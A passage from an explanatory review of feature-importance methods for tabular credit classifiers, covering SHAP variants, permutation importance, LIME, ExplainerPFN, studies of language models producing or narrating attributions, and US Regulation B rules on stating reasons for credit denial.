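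A feature the classifier ignores can look important too. If the score is $x_1$, its correlation with feature 2 is still 0.9. The LendingClub table has a more extreme case, since the highest FICO score in the published examples is always four points above the lowest. If that held for every borrower, a classifier that used only the lowest score could produce exactly the same outputs as one that used only the highest, however many ordinary rows were examined. With query access, one could distinguish them using a single impossible borrower, whose lowest score is changed while the highest is kept fixed.

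### Features that matter only together

Correlations can also miss important features. Suppose features 1 and 2 are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the score is their product:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

The score is equally often 1 and −1 whether feature 1 is 1 or −1, so feature 1 has zero correlation with the score, as does feature 2. The average score is 0. For the case (1, 1), revealing either feature alone leaves the expected score at 0, and revealing the second raises it to 1. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so each gets a SHAP value of 1/2.

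If we add $0.1x_3$ to the score, where feature 3 is another independent ±1 feature, only feature 3 correlates with the score. But its SHAP value has a size of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for each of the other two. Ranking by correlation would put the least important feature first.

This example is extreme, since most interactions leave some trace in the individual features. In the earlier classifier that outputs 1 only when two features are both "yes", each feature has a correlation of 0.58 with the output. Adding noise around a single case can also reveal an interaction. If the product rule applied to continuous features, its slopes at (1, 1) would both be 1, and we could recover them with Stein's lemma. But the noise would reveal nothing about a tree that implements the rule with splits at zero, because noise of 0.1 would almost never move a value from 1 to below 0.

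Checking pairs of features could reveal interactions, but 24 features form 276 pairs. In 16 random rows, about 14 unrelated pairs would, by chance, have products whose correlation with the output exceeded 0.5 in absolute value.

Geng and colleagues suggest that interactions may be why solved examples helped less with XGBoost than with the logistic regression. This is reasonable, because if loan amount matters only when income is low, a solved example about a high-income borrower doesn't show how loan amount affects a low-income one. But they did not measure how much their XGBoost model relied on interactions, and they defined importance differently for the two classifiers. A more direct test would be to retrain XGBoost with only one split per tree, which rules out interactions, and see whether the examples then help more.

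### Sixteen rows and 24 coefficients

Even without correlations or interactions, a short list of rows may not contain enough information to rank the features. Suppose a prompt shows 16 noisy copies of a LendingClub borrower and the exact change in log-odds for each. For a logistic regression, each row gives one linear equation in 24 or more coefficients, so 16 rows are too few to determine them all.

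Sixteen equations in 24 unknowns leave eight unknowns free. In general, one can give any eight features arbitrary coefficients and solve for the other 16 so that every output matches. The same 16 rows therefore fit both a classifier that ignores income and one in which income outweighs everything else.

Class labels contain less information than log-odds. Sixteen yes-or-no labels can form 65,536 patterns, far fewer than the roughly $6 \times 10^{23}$ possible rankings of 24 features. There are only 10,626 possible sets of top four features, so 16 labels could in principle identify the right set, but only if nearly every label ruled out about half of the remaining sets. Labels from random rows are much less informative than that. This limit applies less to Kroeger and colleagues' confident copies, because the choice of copies itself depends on the coefficients.

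Irrelevant features can also correlate with the output by chance. Suppose four independent features matter equally and together determine a numeric output, so each has a correlation of 0.5 with it. In 16 random rows, an irrelevant feature has about a 5% chance of a correlation at least that large in either direction. With 20 irrelevant features, there is about a 64% chance that at least one looks as important as the real ones.

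Agarwal and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of rows their variant of LIME needs, and this bound grows slightly faster than the number of features. In their experiments, which included neural networks with 11 and 15 features, the variant's results were already close to SmoothGrad's with about 100 noisy copies, each paired with a probability instead of a label.

With fewer rows, one has to assume something about the coefficients. The LASSO in effect assumes that most are zero, and L2 regularisation assumes that they are small. A domain prior can also supply the assumption. If a language model assumes that income matters and the borrower's state doesn't, 16 rows may be enough to rank some of the other features. But the assumption still determines the order of any features that the rows can't rank.

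### How should SHAP treat correlated features?

SHAP has a similar problem, because the expected prediction $v(S)$ depends on how one fills in the unknown features. Interventional SHAP draws their values from the whole table, while conditional SHAP draws them only from rows consistent with the known values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two generally agree only when the features are independent.

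For the three-feature score, we again explain the case (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features that have mean zero. Interventional SHAP gives each feature its coefficient times its value, whatever the correlations. Conditional SHAP uses the correlation of 0.9 between features 1 and 2. If we know only that feature 1 is 1, we expect feature 2 to be 0.9, so the expected score is $2 - 0.9 = 1.1$. The expected score is 0.8 if we know only feature 2, and 1 if we know both. We average over the two orders in which we can learn these features, which gives feature 1 a value of $\tfrac12(1.1) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.65$.

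| | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| Feature 2 | −1.0 | 0.35 |
| Feature 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Order by absolute size | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |

The least important feature under one definition is the most important under the other, and Kendall's tau between the two orders is −0.33. The order by covariance (1, 3, 2) has a tau of 0.33 with both, so a language model that ranked the features by covariance would do equally well against either reference. The values 1.1 and 0.8 are the earlier covariances, which explains the partial agreement with conditional SHAP.

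The main objection to conditional SHAP is that it gives credit to features the classifier ignores. In an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), the output equals feature 1, and feature 2 is binary and matches feature 1 with some probability. If that probability is 0.9 and both features are 1, conditional SHAP gives 0.3 to feature 1 and 0.2 to feature 2, while interventional SHAP gives them 0.5 and 0.

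*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains that a nonzero score for feature 2 is consistent with the rule that a feature which never changes the prediction gets zero, because the rule is about $v(S)$, not the classifier. Learning the value of feature 2 changes the expected prediction even though the classifier doesn't use it.

Interventional SHAP has the opposite weakness because it runs the classifier on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a borrower whose lowest FICO score is above their highest. Training does not constrain the classifier's behavior on such inputs. Aas and colleagues warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, although they define a correct explanation as a conditional one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions,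 since the conditional version needs an additional model of how the features are related.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional SHAP value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. Still, the interventional value is the right one for an applicant who wants to know what would change the lender's decision.

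Conditional SHAP did better when the goal was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a LASSO, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. It can also expose proxies, as it did in a linear model of mortality that did not include body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with features such as waist circumference. An auditor could look for hidden dependence on a protected attribute in the same way.

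Interventional Shapley values seem the better reference for testing whether a language model's ranking reflects a particular classifier, since they give zero to any feature the classifier doesn't use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that they are much easier to estimate. Geng and colleagues don't specify whether they used interventional or conditional values for XGBoost. A language model that lists both FICO scores when the classifier uses only one is wrong by the interventional definition but may be right by the conditional one.

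Grouping the features can remove the disagreement. Aas and colleagues propose summing the Shapley values of dependent features and reporting the total. In the three-feature example, features 1 and 2 together get $2 - 1 = 1$ under the interventional definition and $0.65 + 0.35 = 1$ under the conditional one, so the pair ranks just ahead of feature 3 under both.

The two versions also require different kinds of access. Conditional values depend only on combinations of feature values that occur in the data, so someone with only a file of past cases and outputs can estimate them, given enough rows. Interventional values generally require running the classifier on new inputs, unless one assumes the classifier's form.

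## What gives a reliable ranking when the parameters are out of reach?

A standard attribution method usually gives a reliable ranking, because many of these methods need only query access, which means sending rows to the classifier and reading its outputs. A bank that scores applicants with a vendor's model normally has query access. The methods available without it, for example to an auditor who has only a file of past decisions, are much less reliable.

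For a logistic regression, query access is almost as good as having the parameters. Raising a numeric feature by one unit changes the log-odds by that feature's coefficient, so if the classifier returns exact probabilities, 25 queries recover the coefficients of 24 numeric features. Text columns are slightly harder. Switching a borrower from renting to owning reveals only the difference between the two coefficients, because adding a constant to every home-ownership coefficient and subtracting it from the intercept changes no output. Queries are still enough to compute SHAP values, which depend only on these differences. They can't determine the contribution of home ownership as Geng and colleagues define it for their reference ranking, because that depends on the coefficients themselves.

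This shortcut requires knowing that the classifier is a logistic regression. Permutation importance, LIME and model-agnostic SHAP work for any classifier.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a classifier predicts when one column contains the wrong values:

1. Run the classifier on a table of cases with known outcomes and measure its performance.
2. Shuffle one column among the rows, leaving the others alone.
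3. Run the classifier again. The loss in performance is the feature's importance.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, average the results, and do the same for every other column.

mindfulmodeler explains in *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* that permutation importance takes (1 + repetitions × features) times as many predictions as running the table once. By default, scikit-learn shuffles each column five times, so 24 features require 121 passes through the table. For 500 borrowers, that is 60,500 predictions, which is trivial for XGBoost but could be expensive if a vendor charges for each prediction.

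For a linear model, one can work out the result by hand. Replacing $x_j$ with a value $x_j'$ from another row shifts the prediction by $\beta_j(x_j' - x_j)$. If this shift is unrelated to the model's errors, the mean squared error rises by

$$\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{E}\bigl[(x_j' - x_j)^2\bigr] = 2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

The ranking therefore orders features by coefficient size times standard deviation. Ranking by average absolute SHAP value usually gives a similar order, because that value is the coefficient size times the feature's average distance from its mean.

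Permutation importance avoids two of the errors that come from ranking features by correlation. A feature the classifier ignores scores exactly zero, however strongly it correlates with the output. If two features matter only in combination, shuffling either one makes the predictions worse, so both score above zero.

Near-duplicate columns are a problem, though. Suppose a linear model splits its weight equally between the columns for the lowest and highest FICO scores. Each coefficient is half what a single FICO column would have had, so each column gets only a quarter of the importance. Both columns could then rank low even if the model relies heavily on credit scores. Shuffling the two columns together solves this.

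Leave-one-covariate-out, which removes a column and retrains the classifier, makes near-duplicate columns look even less important, because the retrained classifier uses the remaining column instead. It also requires training access, which someone with only query access doesn't have.

Permutation importance also depends on the performance measure. About 86% of the LendingClub loans were repaid, so a classifier might predict repayment for almost everyone. Shuffling a column could then change the predicted probabilities a lot but barely change the accuracy. A measure that uses the probabilities would capture that change. Permutation importance also gives only a global ranking.

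### LIME

LIME fits its linear model around a case in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case.
2. Run the classifier on all of them.
3. Give more weight to the copies closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results and rank the features by its coefficients.

In symbols, with copies $z_i$, weights $w_i$ and classifier $f$, LIME chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimise

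$$\sum_i w_i\Bigl(f(z_i) - b_0 - \sum_j b_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2$$

usually with a penalty that keeps the linear model simple. The cost is one query per copy, or 1,000 per case in the test by Kroeger and colleagues.

LIME's main weakness is that someone has to decide how close the altered copies should be to the original record. Suppose a tree ensemble raises a borrower's risk sharply once revolving utilisation passes 80%, and the borrower is at 75.3%. If the copies vary by about one percentage point, almost none cross the threshold, and utilisation appears not to matter. If they vary by about five points, 17% cross it, and utilisation could rank first. Sarpong and Commey treat this choice of neighbourhood as part of the method's definition and ask researchers to report it.

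### SHAP from outputs alone

TreeExplainer needs to read the trees, but other versions of SHAP need only outputs. One of them follows the definition of the Shapley value directly:

1. Pick a random order of the features and a background row from the table.
2. Replace the background row's values with the borrower's values, one feature at a time in that order, running the classifier after each change.
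3. Credit each change in the output to the feature just replaced.
4. Average over many orders and background rows.

The usual program goes through each order forwards and then backwards, which takes about two runs per feature. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* used four orders per prediction to save time, because the classifier was itself a language model. With 24 features, that would be about 192 runs per background row, or 19,200 with 100 background rows. The backward pass ensures that every pair of features comes in both orders equally often, so interactions between two features are split exactly and only interactions among three or more leave any error from sampling the orders.

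KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP itself, gets the same values from a weighted regression like LIME's. Each feature is either "known" (it has the borrower's value) or "unknown" (it has a background value), and a set $S$ of known features gets the weight

$$w(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With 24 features, a set with one known feature gets about 700,000 times the weight of a set with twelve. With these weights, one doesn't have to choose a neighbourhood. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if one runs the classifier on every set, and approximates them if one runs it on a sample of sets.

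| Method | What it ranks | What it needs besides queries | Runs of the classifier with 24 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation importance | All predictions together | Cases with known outcomes | 121 per row of the table |
| LIME | One prediction | A choice of neighbourhood | About 1,000 |
| SHAP, four orders | One prediction | Background rows | About 192 per background row |

All three methods can run the classifier on implausible rows. A dishonest vendor could exploit this by building a classifier that detects such rows and behaves harmlessly on them. If the vendor is honest, SHAP is probably the best choice for explaining a single prediction, provided the analyst reports the background rows.

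### When there is only a file of past decisions

Without query access, one has to estimate importance from existing rows and outputs. One approach is to train a new classifier to imitate the recorded outputs and then compute its SHAP values. However, the new classifier may use different columns from the original, even if their predictions are almost identical.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, trained a neural network to estimate the SHAP values directly from a table of feature values and the classifier's prediction for each row. The network gets no feature names, parameters or example explanations, and it cannot send the classifier new rows. It is adapted from TabPFN, a transformer that predicts the labels of new rows after reading a labelled table.

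Its training data is entirely synthetic. For each training task, Fonseca and Stoyanovich:

1. generate a random network of causes and effects and use it to produce a table;
2. choose some of its variables as features and one as a yes-or-no outcome;
3. train a small neural network to predict the outcome;
4. compute that network's SHAP values, exactly if there are few features and by sampling if there are many.

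ExplainerPFN learns to predict these SHAP values from the rows and predictions. A correction step then centres each feature's values on zero, rescales them, and makes each row's values add up to the difference between that row's prediction and the average prediction.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested it on 11 public data sets that it had not seen in training. The classifiers included a random forest, and the measure was the Pearson correlation between the estimated and exact SHAP values. They compared ExplainerPFN with ordinary models trained on 2 to 10 cases for which the true SHAP values were available. These are the average correlations for the random forest, calculated from the published results:

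| True SHAP values available for | ExplainerPFN | TabPFN | Random forest as explainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cases | 0.44 | – | – |
| 2 cases | – | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 4 cases | – | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 6 cases | – | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 10 cases | – | 0.55 | 0.53 |

ExplainerPFN used no true explanations but did about as well as a model trained on six, which is impressive. The averages don't support the paper's claim that two examples can be enough for high agreement with SHAP. Someone with about ten explanations from a vendor would do better to train a model on them than to use ExplainerPFN. The main comparison leaves out the simpler approach of training an imitation classifier, so it's unclear how much ExplainerPFN improves on it.

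Results ranged from 0.90 on a data set about forged banknotes to 0.10 on the worst one. In a separate case study, the correlation was only 0.32 for a classifier that predicted public health insurance from age, education, income and sex. ExplainerPFN got the direction of age's effect right but overestimated its size.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich describe this as a general weakness. The network often gets the pattern within a feature right, such as which people's incomes raise the prediction most, but gets the relative size of different features' effects wrong. A ranking for one borrower depends on those relative sizes. Performance also fell as the number of features grew, which is a concern for a table with 24.

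Classifiers that give identical predictions on the file can have different SHAP values, as with the two FICO columns, so the predictions alone can't determine those values. ExplainerPFN therefore estimates the average SHAP values, given the data, over the kinds of classifier it was trained on. This average is also a prior, but it comes from synthetic tables instead of text about lending.

### Can a language model run the queries itself?

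A language model with query access could in principle choose informative changes to the input, see how the classifier responds and work out a ranking. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Lokker, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, but on a text classifier rather than a tabular one. The classifier read descriptions of medical studies and predicted whether their methods were rigorous. Its features were tokens, about 400 per study.

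GPT-4o first defined importance, then hid each token in turn and received the classifier's new output. In ten further rounds, it chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to hide, with all earlier results in the prompt. Finally, it scored every token's importance, 20 tokens at a time. One version of the prompt contained only the tokens' positions, while the other also included the tokens themselves and the criteria for rigour.

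Lokker scored the rankings by hiding tokens in order of importance and averaging the change in the predicted probability, so higher scores are better. Lokker compared the rankings with those from SHAP and from integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the classifier's internals.

| Method | Score over 200 studies |
| --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, with the text | 0.029 |
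| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 |

GPT-4o's importance scores were also almost unrelated to those of the other methods, with correlations of at most 0.032, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.367. Hiding tokens that GPT-4o scored as evidence against rigour should have raised the predicted probability of rigour, but tended to lower it.

A lack of queries can't explain this result. For a text with 512 tokens, SHAP needed only 86 altered versions, while GPT-4o tried one for every token plus at least 100 combinations. GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about one dollar per study.

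GPT-4o defined importance sensibly, almost always as the change in the predicted probability. After the first round, its prompt contained that change for every token. Sorting the tokens by it would have produced a ranking without any judgement, so GPT-4o seems to have failed at turning a long list of results into scores. The study doesn't report how well this sort would have done. The sort might also have scored poorly, because hiding one word from a text often changes the predicted probability very little.

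A table with 24 columns would require far less bookkeeping than 400 tokens, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do much better on tabular data. Even then, there would be little reason to have it do the arithmetic in its answer when a program can do it exactly.

### Agents that run attribution code

A language model that can run code could call an existing SHAP or permutation-importance program and report the result. In scikit-learn, permutation importance takes one function call. The ranking then comes from the program, and the language model makes only a few choices, such as which background rows to use, whether to explain probabilities or log-odds, and how to combine the columns that represent one text feature. A mistake in any of these could change the ranking, but someone reading the code could find it. No published test appears to measure how often language models that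 can run code get these choices right when ranking a tabular classifier's features.

The closest evidence comes from *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026). Its system, FAX, has a language model draft an explanation using tools such as SHAP. FAX then splits the draft into claims and tests doubtful ones by changing the input and running the classifier again. If the draft attributes a prediction to glucose, for instance, changing glucose should change the prediction. FAX removes or rewrites claims that fail.

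Kim and colleagues tested it on gradient-boosted classifiers for diabetes, German credit and reoffending, using a small language model, Qwen3-8B. They measured how often an explanation let another language model correctly predict whether a change to the input would raise or lower the classifier's output. Guessing would score 0.5. They then removed each classifier's most important feature (glucose, loan amount and number of prior crimes), retrained the classifiers and repeated the test.

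| Method | Original classifiers | Most important feature removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model without tools | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Agent with tools but no testing of claims | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| FAX | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The language model without tools scored highest on the original classifiers, presumably because they behaved as their feature names suggest. Its score fell once the classifiers changed, while FAX's did not. This is consistent with the tools providing information about the particular classifier and the language model alone relying on its prior knowledge of the domain. But the evidence is thin, because the test used only 12 questions per data set and the paper's text gives the score of the language model without tools on the changed classifiers as 0.68 instead of 0.60, which would make its fall much smaller.

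Testing claims made a larger difference for agents that play a survival game, where general knowledge is less useful. FAX scored 0.46 there, compared with 0.17 without the tests. When the language model reconsidered its draft instead of running tests, it scored 0.18. The improvement therefore came from querying the system being explained, which raised token use from about 14,900 to 38,700 per question.

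*Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses coding agents to write new types of tabular model that are accurate and whose printed form a language model can use to answer numerical questions. The approach could help a lender who is still choosing a classifier, but it doesn't explain an existing one.

### Putting a computed ranking into words

Once a program has computed the ranking, a language model can put it into words. Geng and colleagues tested the simplest version of this task, copying. Only one of the 3,000 answers contained an altered name. In that answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" but otherwise kept the exact order.

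This test is very easy because the prompt included no borrower's feature values, which might have suggested a different order. A letter to an applicant also has to describe how each feature affected the decision.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested such descriptions. They trained random forests on four data sets about credit, employment and education, and selected 100 people per data set with an unfavourable prediction. Five language models explained each prediction in plain language. The prompt listed the three features with the largest SHAP values, in order and with their signs, along with the person's details and typical values for people with favourable predictions.

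| Language model | Correct feature values | Correct direction | Correct rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Even the best model sometimes changed the order. If all of Claude's ranking mistakes were swaps of two features, about one explanation in nine had the wrong order. That error rate is far higher than in the copying test, even though the list here had three features instead of 24.

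Most errors of direction made the explanation sound more reasonable. In 86% of them, the language model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In a Saudi employment data set, for example, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. In the German credit data, it also tended to put the applicant's checking account first, whatever its SHAP rank. So a domain prior can distort an explanation even when the correct ranking is in the prompt.

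Such errors can affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, more women than men had one to five years of experience, and GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

However, language models don't simply restore the ranking that the classifier should have had. *How good is my story?* (2024) shuffled the SHAP values among the features before requesting an explanation. Every explanation differed from the true values in order or direction, so the language model had at least partly followed the false ones.

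These errors are easy to check for because the correct answer is known. Van den Bulck and colleagues had another language model extract the features, directions and ranks from each explanation, and compared them with the SHAP values. The extraction was fully correct for 94 of the 100 explanations they checked by hand. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that sends explanations with such errors back for correction. It is safer to have a program print the features, values and directions, and let the language model write only the sentences around them.

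### What US lenders have to tell applicants

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders who deny credit to disclose the main reasons. Under the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that used a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Lenders must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB gives the age of a car as an example.

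A plausible list of risk factors is therefore not enough. A language model that infers reasons from feature names would probably leave out an odd factor such as the age of a car, which is the kind the lender has to disclose. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a correct list of names can be enough without any generated text.

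These requirements appear to still apply after recent changes. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular about denials based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the requirements are in the official interpretation, which does not depend on that circular. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), an article by the law firm Venable, lists three key changes in an April 2026 rule, and none concerns the reasons for denial.

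The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One picks the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For a linear score, these shortfalls are the SHAP values with the sign reversed, if all applicants are used as background rows. Another compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score. The credit-risk test used uncentred contributions as the logistic regression's reference, and these match neither method. Rankings by absolute size can also include features that helped the applicant, which a lender would have to remove before choosing the reasons.

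The choice of comparison group can determine whether there are any reasons to report. In a third of the cases from Van den Bulck and colleagues' student data, all three top features pointed towards passing, although the student received the unfavourable decision. The cutoff was a 10% predicted risk of failing, so a student could presumably have a lower risk than average and still be above it. Comparing rejected applicants with people who just passed avoids this problem. For an additive score, the differences on the individual factors add up to the difference in total score. That total is negative for a rejected applicant, so at least one factor must have counted against them.
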